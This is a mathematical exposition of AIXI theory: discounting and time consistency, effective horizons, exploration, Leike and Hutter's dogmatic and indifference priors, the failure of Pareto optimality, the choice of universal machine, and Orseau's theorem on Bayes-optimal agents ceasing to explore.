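Under geometric discounting, the reward at step $k$ has weight $\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, cashing in at step $k$ contributes $0.99^k \cdot k/(k+1)$ to the discounted sum. Waiting one more step multiplies this by

$$0.99 \cdot \frac{(k+1)^2}{k(k+2)}$$

Since $k(k+2) = (k+1)^2 - 1$, the factor is greater than 1 exactly when $(k+1)^2 < 100$. Waiting is therefore better up to step 8, makes no difference at step 9, and is worse from step 10 on. Cashing in at step 9 or 10 is worth about 0.822, compared with 0.495 at step 1 and 0.779 at step 20. If the agent waits when indifferent, it cashes in at step 10 and receives 10/11.

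For other values of $\gamma$, the number 100 becomes $1/(1-\gamma)$. An agent with $\gamma = 0.9999$ waits until step 100, after a tie at step 99. There is always a last step at which waiting is worthwhile, however patient the agent is.

### When a plan stays the best plan

The geometric agent also keeps to its plan, unlike the agent with the moving window, which changes its plan at every step. When the geometric agent reaches step 5, collecting its reward at step 10 is still better than collecting it at step 20, by the same ratio as before.

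To make this precise, Lattimore and Hutter allow the agent a new list of weights at each step. Write $d_t^k$ for the weight that the agent, at step $k$, gives to the reward at step $t$. The discounting is time-consistent if, in every environment and after every history, the policy that was best under the earlier weights is still best under the later ones. They prove that this holds exactly when, for each $k$, there is a positive number $\alpha_k$ such that

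$$d_t^k = \alpha_k\, d_t^1 \quad \text{for all } t \ge k$$

The weights may all grow or shrink by the same positive factor, since this doesn't change which policy is best, but their ratios must stay the same. If the ratio between the weights of two future steps changes, one can build an environment that offers a choice between a reward at one step and a reward at the other, with sizes chosen so that the agent switches its choice. For the two-step window, steps 2 and 3 have weights 1 and 0 as seen from step 1, but 1 and 1 as seen from step 2.

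The easiest way to guarantee consistency is to give each time step a weight once and never change it. The definition of value used for AIXI does this with the list $\gamma_1, \gamma_2, \ldots$. A fixed lifetime is one such list. Apart from rescaling, every time-consistent discount function has this form.

Economists more often let the weight depend only on the delay, so that a reward $n$ steps away always has weight $w_n$. Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that geometric discounting is the only time-consistent choice of this kind. After one step, delays of $n$ and $n+1$ become delays of $n-1$ and $n$. Consistency requires $w_{n+1}/w_n = w_n/w_{n-1}$, so each weight must be the same multiple of the one before.

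People often fail this test. Many prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days, but would take 100 dollars today over 110 tomorrow. Hyperbolic discounting reproduces this reversal, for example with weight $1/(1+n)$ for a delay of $n$ days. Thirty days before the first payment, the two sums are worth 100/31 = 3.23 and 110/32 = 3.44. On the day of the first payment, they are worth 100 and 110/2 = 55.

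Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation*, simulated agents that know their environment and can either take a reward of 4 at once or take six actions, of which only the last is rewarded, with 1,000. At one setting, the hyperbolic agent planned at each of the 200 steps to take the 4 now and start the longer path at the next step. It never started that path and collected 792 in total, while a patient agent collected 33,000. A geometric agent with $\gamma = 0.3$ also collected 792, but it followed its plan, which was to take the small reward every time.

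### An agent that foresees its changes of mind

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) calls time inconsistency "an artifact of bad planning", because the agent wrongly predicts its own later actions. An agent could avoid this error by treating its later selves as other players in a game, each with its own weights. Lattimore and Hutter prove that such a game always has an equilibrium, a policy that no single self would want to depart from at its own step.

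For the two-step window there are exactly two equilibria. In one, the agent is willing to cash in at odd steps. Since the agent at step 3 would cash in for 3/4, the agent at step 2 prefers to wait rather than take 2/3. Waiting at step 1 would then bring nothing within the window, so the agent cashes in immediately for 1/2. In the other equilibrium, the agent is willing to cash in at even steps, so it waits at step 1 and gets 2/3 at step 2.

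With foresight, the agent thus avoids getting nothing, but foresight doesn't determine which equilibrium its selves will follow. Lattimore and Hutter see this as another reason to use time-consistent discounting.

Small inconsistencies in discounting do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter bound the loss by the total difference between the successive lists of weights, so rounding errors in a geometric discount function hardly matter. Ignoring rewards far enough in the future also does little harm. Game-playing programs commonly search a fixed number of moves ahead, and Lattimore and Hutter suspect that this rarely causes serious trouble because few strategic games reward endless postponement.

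### How far ahead the agent looks

Time consistency leaves a wide choice of discount functions, which differ in how far ahead they make the agent look. The effective horizon measures this distance. Leike defines it, for a small fraction $\varepsilon$, as the smallest number of steps after which at most $\varepsilon$ of the remaining discount weight is left:

$$H_t(\varepsilon) = \min\{h : \Gamma_{t+h}/\Gamma_t \le \varepsilon\}$$

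Rewards beyond this horizon can change the value by at most $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon$ = 1%, the four main cases work out as follows.

- **Finite lifetime.** With equal weights up to step $m$, there are $m-t+1$ steps left at step $t$, and the horizon is 99% of them. It shrinks as the agent ages.
- **Geometric.** Here $\Gamma_{t+h}/\Gamma_t = \gamma^h$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ this falls to 1% when $h$ reaches $\ln 0.01/\ln 0.99 \approx 458.2$, so the horizon is 459 steps at every age.
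- **$\gamma_t = 1/(t(t+1))$.** The weights from step $t$ on add up to $1/t$, so $\Gamma_{t+h}/\Gamma_t = t/(t+h)$. This falls to 1% at $h = 99t$, and the horizon grows in proportion to age.
- **$\gamma_t = e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$.** The remaining weight is about $2e^{-\sqrt{t}}$. It falls to a fraction $\varepsilon$ when $\sqrt{t+h} = \sqrt{t} + \ln(1/\varepsilon)$, which gives $h \approx 2\sqrt{t}\,\ln(1/\varepsilon) + (\ln(1/\varepsilon))^2$, or about $9.2\sqrt{t} + 21$ for 1%. (Leike's table omits the factor 2.)

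| Discount function | 1% horizon at step 100 | 1% horizon at step 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime of 20,000 steps | 19,702 | 9,901 |
| Geometric, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 459 | 459 |
| $e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$ | about 113 | about 942 |
| $1/(t(t+1))$ | 9,900 | 990,000 |

One of Hutter's examples shows the difference between a constant and a growing horizon. An agent receives one reward of 1, then two of 0, three of 1, four of 0, and so on, so its average reward tends to 1/2. Under geometric discounting, the runs eventually become much longer than the horizon, so the value is close to 1 at the start of a long run of ones, close to 0 at the start of a long run of zeros, and never converges. With discount weights $1/(t(t+1))$, the horizon covers more and more runs, and the value tends to 1/2. Hutter proves that if the weights never increase and the average reward and discounted value both have limits,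 those limits are equal.

Using average reward would avoid discounting, but it would also ignore what happens in any finite stretch of time. An agent could waste its first million steps without lowering its long-run average.

### How much exploration is worth

The horizon also determines how much an agent will pay for information. In the earlier choice between safe and risky, suppose the agent gives environment B, where risky pays more, a probability $p$ of only 1 in 1,000. A trial of risky loses 0.5 once if the agent is in A, and gains 0.5 at this step and every later one if it is in B. It is therefore better than never trying when

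$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{\gamma_t}{\Gamma_t}$$

where the right-hand side is the current step's share of the remaining discount weight.

With $\gamma = 0.99$ this share is always 1/100. The odds of B are 1 to 999, so the agent plays safe forever, even if it is in B. With $1/(t(t+1))$ the share is $1/(t+1)$, and a trial becomes better than never trying at step 999. The agent waits until about step 2,000 to try the risky action, because the share keeps falling. With $e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$ it waits about 250,000 steps. An agent with a lifetime of 20,000 steps tries the risky action at step 1, since information is most valuable to it at the start.

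A constant horizon thus permanently limits how unlikely a possibility can be and still be worth testing. The same happens with slot machines. Hutter cites results showing that, for every $\gamma$ below 1, a Bayes-optimal agent can get stuck on an inferior machine.

With a growing horizon, an agent can explore for longer and longer periods while giving up a smaller and smaller share of its value. Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* uses this to prove a result for the class of Markov decision processes in which some policy keeps returning to every state. If the ratio of consecutive discount weights approaches 1, so that the horizon grows without limit, the value of the Bayes-optimal policy for this class converges to the optimal value. A horizon that grows like $\sqrt{t}$ is enough. The result relies on the ability to return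 to every state, and a similar condition comes up again with Thompson sampling.

### Why no discount function is neutral

An agent's discount function is part of its goal, so two agents with the same beliefs but different discount functions can choose different actions without either making a mistake. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) notes that the standard geometric form does not follow from rationality. Economists adopted it because it is easy to work with, and Paul Samuelson, who proposed it in 1937, stressed that its assumptions were arbitrary.

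Geometric discounting with $\gamma = 0.99$ suits an agent that has a 1% chance of dying at every step. Hutter recommends weights like $1/t^2$ because they require no fixed time scale, and he compares the resulting agent to people, who at age $k$ seldom plan for much more than the next $k$ years. Lattimore and Hutter also discuss using no discount function, but the environments must then give less and less reward over time. This restricts which environments the agent can face, and the designer can no longer directly set how patient the agent is.

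*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* calls the horizon the "only significant arbitrariness" in AIXI and leaves open whether it matters much. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* suggests that a large enough horizon or a general enough prior would remove most problems of balancing exploration and exploitation. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter still expected AIXI to be essentially independent of the horizon, though he had no proof.

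But a longer horizon makes optimality harder to reach. The optimal value includes every reward within the horizon, even those an agent can reach only through a long series of unrewarding actions. As the horizon grows, the agent has to test longer series to be sure it isn't missing anything, and it gives up reward while testing them.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011) proved in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* that this can make even a modest goal unattainable. The goal is an agent whose average shortfall from the optimal value goes to zero in every deterministic computable environment. Such an agent exists for geometric discounting but not for the discount $1/(t(t+1))$.

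## Two priors that make a Bayes-optimal agent fail

AIXI depends on an arbitrary choice of universal Turing machine, which determines which environments count as simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter showed that this choice can outweigh everything the agent ever observes. Hutter had at first regarded the horizon as the only significant arbitrary choice in AIXI, and the choice of machine had seemed harmless because changing it alters every program length by at most a constant. The paper constructs two priors that give positive weight to every environment in AIXI's class, as a universal prior must. One makes AIXI follow almost any policy the prior's designer picks, and the other makes it indifferent between all policies.

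### The dogmatic prior

The first construction starts with a universal mixture, shrinks all its weights by the same factor, and adds some of the freed weight to a single environment from the class. Every environment still has positive weight, so the result is also a universal mixture.

Now choose any policy $\pi$ that a program can compute, such as always doing nothing. Leike and Hutter define an environment $\nu$ that copies the original mixture $\xi$ for as long as the agent's actions agree with $\pi$. At the first action that departs from $\pi$, and at every step after it, $\nu$ returns a reward of 0. They call this state hell. The new mixture is

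$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. The weights may add up to less than 1, as they may in any universal prior.

As long as the agent obeys $\pi$, the environments $\nu$ and $\xi$ give every percept the same probability. Bayes' rule moves weight only between hypotheses that predict different things, so the odds between these two never change:

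$$w(\nu \mid h) = \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}, \qquad w(\xi \mid h) = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the weights of $\nu$ and $\xi$ are 0.909 and 0.091, and they don't change while the agent follows $\pi$. If the agent departs from $\pi$, it gets a value of 0 with probability 0.909 and at most 1 with probability 0.091, so departing is worth at most 0.091. Following $\pi$ is worth the same in $\nu$ as in $\xi$, so if its value in $\xi$ is above 0.1, following it is the only optimal choice. Leike and Hutter prove this for every computable policy and every $\varepsilon$. They call the prior dogmatic because the fear of hell makes AIXI conform to an arbitrary ideology.

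In the Two Coins Game with fair coins, let the dogma be "always guess 2", which earns an average of 0.25 per round, well above 0.1. The agent sees the number of heads each round, so it soon learns that one head comes up half the time. It still guesses 2 because it believes that guessing 1 would probably end all reward. A single winning guess of 1 would refute $\nu$ and permanently free the agent from the dogma, but it never makes that guess. It abandons the dogma only if the expected value of obeying falls to about $\varepsilon$ or below, when it has little reward left to lose. With a smaller $\varepsilon$, the agent will keep following worse policies.

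It follows that AIXI can imitate any computable policy so closely that, in every environment, their values at the start differ by less than any chosen margin. If the agent has a finite lifetime, then for every policy there is a universal prior that makes AIXI follow it. The policy need not be computable, because a program can store the finitely many actions in a table.

Leike and Hutter give examples from standard learning problems. When the task is to predict the next bit of a sequence, a policy that gets every third bit right earns 1/3 per step. An AIXI whose dogmatic prior makes it follow that policy does worse than random guessing, which earns 1/2. On a row of slot machines, a dogmatic AIXI can stay forever on any machine that sometimes pays out.

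Hutter's convergence result covers Markov decision processes in which the agent can return to every state. It holds even under a dogmatic prior, as long as the prior covers only this class and the horizon keeps growing. Leike notes that the guarantee is lost if the horizon is bounded. No hell in this class lasts forever, but a long enough spell without reward can fill nearly all of a bounded horizon.

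### The indifference prior

The second construction needs an agent with a finite lifetime of $m$ steps. With two actions, 0 and 1, Leike and Hutter define a new universal machine $U'$ in terms of an ordinary one, $U$:

$$U'(s_{1:m}\,p,\; a_{1:t}) = U(p,\; a_{1:t} \text{ xor } s_{1:t})$$

The machine $U'$ treats the first $m$ bits of its program as a key $s$. It combines each action with the matching key bit using xor, which gives 0 if the two bits agree and 1 if they differ, so the key 110 turns the actions 101 into 011. It then passes the result to the rest of the program, $p$, which runs on $U$.

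All keys have the same length and therefore the same weight, $2^{-m}$. Whichever action the agent takes, half of the keys pass it on as 0 and half as 1. The probabilities of the percepts therefore don't depend on the actions, so every policy has the same value, and AIXI's choices depend only on how it breaks ties. With more than two actions, modular addition replaces xor.

Experience does not help, because each step uses a fresh key bit. An agent with a lifetime of 100 steps might receive a reward of 1 after every action 0 and nothing after every action 1 for the first 50 steps. At step 51 it would still expect the same reward from both actions, because the past contains no information about the 51st bit of the key.

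This prior applies less widely than the dogmatic one because its machine must be built for a specific lifetime of $m$ steps. An agent that lives longer is no longer indifferent. The machine is also obviously odd, since it has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer.

### Why prediction survives a change of machine

Solomonoff's theory of prediction uses the same kind of prior but doesn't have this problem. For any two universal machines $U$ and $V$, each machine's prior is at least a constant multiple of the other's. As *Realism about the external world* (2026) explains, theorists therefore treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant and prove only theorems that hold for every machine.

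Suppose a program of $\ell$ bits makes the universal machine imitate a rival predictor. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) derives that the universal prior then gives any sequence at least $2^{-\ell}$ times the probability that the rival gives it. If both predictors are scored by the logarithm of the probability they assigned to what actually happened, the universal predictor therefore falls behind by at most $\ell$ bits, however long the sequence.

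The dogmatic prior does little harm to prediction, but it can make an agent act badly. The mixture $\xi'$ gives every series of percepts at least $\varepsilon/2$ times its probability under $\xi$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a forecaster who uses $\xi'$ therefore loses at most $\log_2 20$, or about 4.3 bits, over all time compared with one who uses $\xi$. Along an obedient history, the two mixtures predict each next percept identically. Yet AIXI with the same prior earns half of what it could in every round of the Two Coins Game.

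Unlike a forecaster, an agent sees only the consequences of its own actions, so AIXI never tests the false part of $\nu$, which concerns only the actions it avoids. AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but its choices also depend on its beliefs about the actions it doesn't take. A constant factor in the weights adds a fixed number of bits to a forecaster's loss, but it can reverse an agent's ranking of two actions and so determine what evidence the agent ever sees.

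Prediction can also suffer from a bad choice of machine. Young points out that a poor enough machine makes the bound on the loss arbitrarily large. With the machine behind the indifference prior, every program has more than $m$ bits, so the usual bound on wrong predictions guarantees nothing about the first $m$ steps. But the bound is always finite, and it covers the forecaster's total loss over all time.

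### Every policy is Pareto optimal

In 2002 Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal. This holds for every universal prior, so AIXI remains Pareto optimal even with a bad choice of universal machine. But Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal, which makes the property worthless.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some policy $\tilde\pi$ does at least as well as $\pi$ in every environment and better in at least one. Then there is a history $h'$ that both policies could produce, after which $\pi$ takes an action $\alpha$, $\tilde\pi$ takes a different action, and some discount weight is still left. Let $k$ be the step at which they make this choice.

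Leike and Hutter now construct a "buddy environment" for $\pi$. It returns the percepts of $h'$ one after another. At step $k$ it checks the agent's action, and then pays 1 forever if that action was $\alpha$ and 0 forever if it was anything else. Both policies collect the same rewards before step $k$. Afterwards $\pi$ receives everything and $\tilde\pi$ nothing, so the value of $\pi$ is higher by

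$$\frac{\Gamma_k}{\Gamma_1} > 0$$

This contradicts the assumption that $\tilde\pi$ never does worse.

The buddy environment is computable even if $\pi$ is not, because it needs only a finite list of percepts and one action. It therefore belongs to AIXI's environment class and to much smaller ones. A player who always guesses 0 in the Two Coins Game is Pareto optimal, and so is an agent that tries to earn as little as possible. For each of them, some environment rewards a choice that a supposedly better policy would not make.

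### Legg-Hutter intelligence

Pareto optimality fails because a win in one strange environment cancels any number of losses elsewhere. A criterion can avoid this by weighting the environments and adding up the results. Legg and Hutter did so in *Universal Intelligence*, where they define the intelligence of a policy as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

This is the value of the policy in the universal mixture before anything has happened. Hutter calls a policy with the highest possible score balanced Pareto optimal. AIXI has the highest score by construction, as long as the same machine defines both AIXI's prior and the measure.

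Legg and Hutter argued that the measure ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low, as does the chess computer Deep Blue, which does well in one complicated environment and badly in most others. An agent that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher, and it improves further if it remembers more of its history or looks two steps ahead. They acknowledged that changing the machine can alter the ranking, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines are simple.

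Leike and Hutter proved three results that show how far the ranking can move when nothing restricts the machine.

The first prior turns AIXI into one of the least intelligent agents. No policy scores exactly 0, because the class includes an environment that gives reward 1 whatever the agent does. Some policy comes arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score, and a program can imitate it by storing its first $k$ actions, because little discount weight remains after step $k$. If this program becomes the dogma of a new machine, AIXI on that machine imitates the program and scores close to the minimum on the original machine.

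The second result keeps AIXI the same and changes the measure. Let $a_1$ be AIXI's first action. Suppose an environment always gives reward 0 if the agent starts with $a_1$ and always gives reward 1 otherwise. If the measure gives this environment a weight of 0.999, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every policy with a different first action scores at least 0.999.

The third result is that for any computable policy and any margin, there is a machine under which the policy scores within that margin of the top. The proof again makes the policy a dogma. AIXI has the top score on that machine and imitates the policy, so the policy scores nearly as much. Even doing nothing can come close to maximal intelligence, because the dogmatic prior lowers the value of the alternatives until none scores much higher than inaction. It does not make inaction more rewarding.

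Leike and Hutter concluded that these results undermine "all existing optimality properties for AIXI". They thought AIXI might still serve as a gold standard, but only relative to a choice of universal Turing machine.

### The search for a natural machine

One reply is that no one would choose such machines. Leike and Hutter call them unnatural and suggest that their results could guide the search for a natural one, but a precise definition of "natural" is hard to find.

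Hutter had proposed to require that a short program can simulate the chosen machine on some reference machine $U$. Leike and Hutter also consider the reverse requirement, that the chosen machine can simulate $U$ with a short program. For their own two constructions, they give these upper bounds on the extra bits needed:

| Prior | To run the bad machine on $U$ | To run $U$ on the bad machine |
|---|---|---|
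| Indifference | $K(U) + K(m)$ + a constant | $m$ |
| Dogmatic | $K(U) + K(\pi) + K(\varepsilon)$ + a constant | $-\log_2 \varepsilon$, rounded up |

For a lifetime of a million steps, the indifference machine needs up to a million bits to simulate $U$, so a limit on program length could exclude it. The dogmatic machine is much closer to $U$, needing only four bits to simulate it when $\varepsilon = 0.1$. A dogma such as "do nothing" also adds very little to the program $U$ needs to simulate the dogmatic machine, because the dogma's own program is very short. Any limit strict enough to exclude this machine would also exclude many harmless ones, and someone would still have to choose $U$.

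Müller (2010), in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to do without a reference machine. He starts with a string of a million random bits, which has a probability of about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ on an ordinary machine. A second machine prints this string if its program is 0, and if the program starts with 1, it runs the rest on the ordinary machine. The second machine is also universal, but on it the string has a probability above 1/2.

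The odd machine needs only one extra bit to imitate the ordinary one, while the ordinary machine needs the whole string to imitate the odd one. Müller therefore proposed weighting machines by a random walk. At each step, the current machine receives a random bit, and the walk moves to the machine it now behaves like. If the walk had settled into fixed long-run frequencies, machines that are easy to imitate would have received high weights, and the average over all machines with these weights would have been a natural prior.

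Müller proved that no such frequencies exist. He constructed an endless chain of machines in which each imitates the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1, so the walk can continue down the chain forever and never return. He compares the chain to a computer virus because each machine mostly produces slightly altered copies of itself. The walk does settle for some restricted sets of machines, but renaming the outputs, by swapping one string for another throughout, gives a different set with equally good properties. Müller concluded that this ambiguity rules out every way of removing the dependence on the machine, including approaches unlike his own.

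The same renaming affects AIXI. Each environment has a number in a list, and its complexity is the complexity of that number. If a new machine swaps the numbers of a fair coin and a dogmatic environment, the dogmatic environment becomes the simple one. Each machine's numbering looks artificial from the standpoint of the other.

Taking a weighted average over all universal machines does not avoid the choice of machine. Young proves that every such average is the universal prior of some single machine, so choosing the weights amounts to choosing a machine.

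Symmetry is a more promising requirement. Leike and Hutter mention a 2013 proposal by Legg and Joel Veness for a prior under which random actions score 1/2. A prior has this property if it gives each environment the same weight as its mirror image, in which every reward $r$ becomes $1-r$. The dogmatic environment then has a counterpart that gives reward 1 forever after the first departure from the dogma. If the dogma ignores percepts, as "do nothing" does, the chance of getting reward 1 forever offsets the chance of getting 0 forever, and a departure is worth about 1/2. This is an improvement, but AIXI still follows a dogma that yields 0.6 when another policy would yield 1.

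The objection that the priors are contrived is partly right. The theorems show that bad machines exist, but leave open whether AIXI does well with a machine most people would call simple. They do rule out any guarantee of good performance that holds for every universal machine. For prediction, that kind of guarantee made the choice of machine seem unimportant. A guarantee limited to natural machines would first require a definition of which machines are natural.

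### Is optimality relative to a prior enough?

Another reply is to accept the theorems and claim a weaker form of optimality. *From AGI to ASI*, whose authors include Hutter, Legg and Wyeth, says the "precise sense in which AIXI is optimal" is that no other agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's prior. Another agent may still do better in a particular environment.

On this view a machine encodes background knowledge, and an agent with bad background knowledge acts badly. Even the dogmatic agent's refusal to explore is reasonable given its beliefs, because an agent that is 91% sure that a departure leads to hell would be foolish to give up a reward of 0.25 to find out. Its beliefs are at fault, and someone else could correct them by showing it a history in which a departure was well rewarded.

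This remedy works against the dogmatic prior, because one reward after a departure refutes $\nu$. It fails against the indifference prior, because no history makes one action look better than another within the agent's lifetime. It also requires an outsider who knows which evidence is missing.

Optimality relative to a prior also excludes very little. Under some universal prior, every policy is optimal if the agent's lifetime is finite, and every computable policy is arbitrarily close to optimal if it is infinite. Calling an agent optimal in this sense is therefore informative only if the prior is specified. Likewise, the statement in *From AGI to ASI* that AIXI automatically solves the trade-off between exploration and exploitation is true only relative to AIXI's prior. With a dogmatic prior, the solution can be not to explore at all.

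*From AGI to ASI* acknowledges that the choice of machine may be a practical problem as well as a theoretical one. It suggests collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor on them. The data would take over part of the machine's role, but they could refute a dogma only if they included departures from it.

Wyeth takes a still weaker position at AIXI Labs, an organisation that studies the safety of AI systems using variants of AIXI. His provisional "modest stance" is that AIXI is the minimal model rich enough to capture the problem of making a superintelligent system do what people want. The theorems don't contradict this, since a model can be useful for studying a problem without being optimal at anything. But they do limit what one can learn from AIXI, because a result that holds for only some machines may not carry over to a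 real system, whose built-in assumptions nobody chose by picking a machine. AIXI Labs also makes the stronger claim that AIXI is the maximum theoretical limit of AI capabilities, which is true only relative to a prior.

Other critics reject the preference for simplicity itself. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports Legg and Hutter's idea of judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor. *The Wrong Razor* (2026) argues against the razor with a theorem that, on any finite set of hypotheses, every prior that gives each of them positive weight is a simplicity prior for some code, to within a factor of two.

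We can give each hypothesis with probability $p$ a codeword of $-\log_2 p$ bits, rounded up. Three hypotheses with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 then get codewords of 1, 2 and 4 bits. If each bit halves a hypothesis's weight, the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.0625, each more than half of the original probability. Since these weights add up to less than 1, there is a code with these lengths in which no codeword is the beginning of another. If the strangest hypothesis had probability 0.6, it would get the shortest codeword. A preference for short descriptions therefore rules out no prior on such a set until someone fixes the code. This agrees with Leike and Hutter's results, in which a new machine makes a dogmatic environment simple.

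*The Wrong Razor* proposes choosing the weakest correct description instead of the shortest. A description is weak if it remains compatible with many further commitments. An earlier paper, *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024), reports proofs that choosing the weakest policy is necessary and sufficient for learning from as few examples as possible, while choosing the simplest is neither. Weakness is the number of compatible possibilities, so renaming or re-encoding them doesn't change it.

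Although this rule avoids the arbitrary choice of a code, its optimality still depends on an assumption about the prior. *The Wrong Razor* proves that the weakest correct description is Bayes-optimal if the requirements the agent has not yet met are exchangeable, which means that swapping them leaves their joint probability unchanged. A dogmatic environment violates the spirit of this assumption by rewarding one policy and punishing all others, and nothing in the agent's past can show that it is not in such an environment.

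## A Bayes-optimal agent that stops exploring

With a dogmatic prior, AIXI doesn't experiment at all because it expects experimenting to turn out badly. A Bayes-optimal agent with an ordinary prior does experiment, but it can stop too early and keep taking the worse of two actions forever. This can happen even with just two slot machines.

### Giving up on the better machine

One machine, the safe arm, always pays 0.5. The other, the risky arm, pays 1 or 0. It is either good, paying 1 with probability 0.8, or bad, paying 1 with probability 0.2, and the agent at first considers these equally likely. The agent discounts geometrically with $\gamma = 0.9$.

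A good arm is four times as likely as a bad one to produce a success, and a quarter as likely to produce a failure. The probability that the arm is good starts at 1/2, so the odds that it is good are $4^d$, where $d$ is the number of successes minus the number of failures. The probability is 1/5 when there has been one more failure than successes, and 1/17 when there have been two more.

The safe arm gives the agent no information, and under geometric discounting the agent weighs future rewards the same way at every step. So once the safe arm is the better choice, it stays the better choice. The agent switches permanently to the safe arm when the probability it assigns to the risky arm being good falls below some threshold.

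At the threshold, the agent is indifferent between quitting now and pulling the risky arm until failures have gained one on successes. Let $T$ be the number of pulls this takes, and let $x$ be the average of $0.9^T$, counted as 0 if it never happens. The first pull either fails, which ends the experiment, or succeeds, after which failures have to gain two. If the arm pays with probability $\theta$, then

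$$x = 0.9\,\big[(1-\theta) + \theta x^2\big]$$

The relevant solution is 0.213 for a good arm and 0.850 for a bad one. The experiment takes up a share $1-x$ of the discount weight, which is 0.787 with a good arm and 0.150 with a bad one. During the experiment the agent gains 0.3 per step on average if the arm is good, and loses 0.3 if it is bad. If $p$ is the probability of a good arm, pulling is worthwhile when

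$$0.3 \cdot 0.787\,p > 0.3 \cdot 0.150\,(1-p)$$

which means $p > 0.16$. When failures are one ahead, $p$ is 0.2 and the agent continues, even though it expects only 0.32 from the next pull. When failures are two ahead, $p$ is about 0.06 and it quits for good.

Suppose the arm is good. Let $h$ be the probability that the number of failures minus the number of successes ever rises by one from its current value. Either the next pull fails, or it succeeds and the difference then has to rise by two, so $h = 0.2 + 0.8h^2$. The solutions are 1/4 and 1. Since a good arm succeeds more often than it fails, $h = 1/4$. For failures to get two ahead, the difference has to rise by one twice, so the agent abandons a good arm with probability 1/16. It then earns 0.5 per step forever instead of an average of 0.8.

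The agent's beliefs are still well calibrated when this happens. It eventually abandons every bad arm. Out of 32 risky arms, half of them good, it will abandon all 16 bad ones and, on average, one good one. When it abandons an arm, it gives that arm a 1/17 probability of being good, which is the fraction of abandoned arms that are good.

A more patient agent is less likely to abandon a good arm. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the threshold is about 0.021, the agent quits when failures outnumber successes by three, and the probability of abandoning a good arm is 1/64. With $\gamma = 0.999$, it quits when failures outnumber successes by five, and the probability is 1/1,024.

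Economists call this incomplete learning. Michael Rothschild described it in 1974 using the example of a shop that does not know how its prices affect its sales. A shop that experiments in the most profitable way may still settle permanently on the wrong price, and two shops with identical customers may settle on different prices.

A few more pulls could restore the agent's belief in the good arm, but it never makes them. *AIXIjs* (2017), a thesis with an interactive demonstration of AIXI and related agents, uses the term "Bayes Hell" for a different case, in which the agent gives the truth a probability of zero.

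### What the agent learns about its own policy

The agent that wrongly abandoned the risky arm correctly expects 0.5 per step from its policy. It estimates that always pulling the risky arm would yield 4/17 per step, or about 0.24, but the true value is 0.8. The agent's experience will never correct this second estimate.

The correct estimate illustrates a general theorem, on-policy value convergence. If the true environment $\mu$ is in the agent's class and the agent follows a policy $\pi$, then with probability 1

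$$V_\xi^\pi(h_{<t}) - V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t}) \to 0$$

The proof starts from the fact that the mixture contains $\mu$ with weight $w(\mu)$, so it gives every event at least $w(\mu)$ times the probability that $\mu$ gives it. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins showed in 1962 that under this condition the predictions of the mixture merge with the true probabilities, meaning that the largest difference between the two, over all future events, goes to zero. Since values lie between 0 and 1, a policy's values under the mixture and under $\mu$ can differ by no more than this largest difference.

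The same policy $\pi$ appears in both terms and also produces the history. The theorem therefore does not determine what the agent believes about policies it does not follow. *From AGI to ASI* says that AIXI has the guarantees of Solomonoff's theory of prediction, including the fewest prediction errors on average over all computable environments. But an agent that always plays safe makes no prediction errors, because it receives 0.5 every time.

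### Orseau's theorem

Hutter conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, meaning that its average shortfall from the optimal value goes to zero in each of them. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010. Lattimore and Hutter explain that his proof covers every Bayesian agent with a static prior for this class, and that its key step is to show that AIXI eventually stops exploring. They found this somewhat surprising, because researchers normally assume that Bayesian agents balance exploration and exploitation in a principled way.

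The argument assumes that the discount function is computable and that some discount weight remains after every step, so future rewards never stop counting. The effective horizon can stay constant or grow.

Consider an environment $\mu$ with two actions, "stay" and "explore". Staying gives a reward of 0.5. Exploring sends the agent into a corridor where every reward is 0 whatever it does, and then returns it to where it started. If the agent enters at step $t$, the corridor lasts for the agent's horizon $H_t(1/t)$, which is the number of steps until only a fraction $1/t$ of the discount weight is left. At step 1,000, this is 688 steps for geometric discounting with $\gamma = 0.99$ and 999,000 steps for the weights $1/(t(t+1))$.

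Suppose AIXI enters the corridor infinitely often. Each time, the true value of its policy is at most $1/t$, because it can get no more rewards until after the corridor. Since this bound goes to zero, on-policy convergence implies that AIXI's own estimate of its value at these moments also goes to zero.

But AIXI's estimate can't fall that far. The environment $\mu$ is deterministic and has predicted every percept correctly, so its posterior weight is never below its prior weight $w(\mu)$. Staying forever is worth 0.5 in $\mu$, so it is worth at least $w(\mu)/2$ in the mixture. AIXI follows the policy with the highest value in the mixture, so its estimate is always at least $w(\mu)/2$. This contradicts the assumption, so there is a step $t_0$ after which AIXI never explores.

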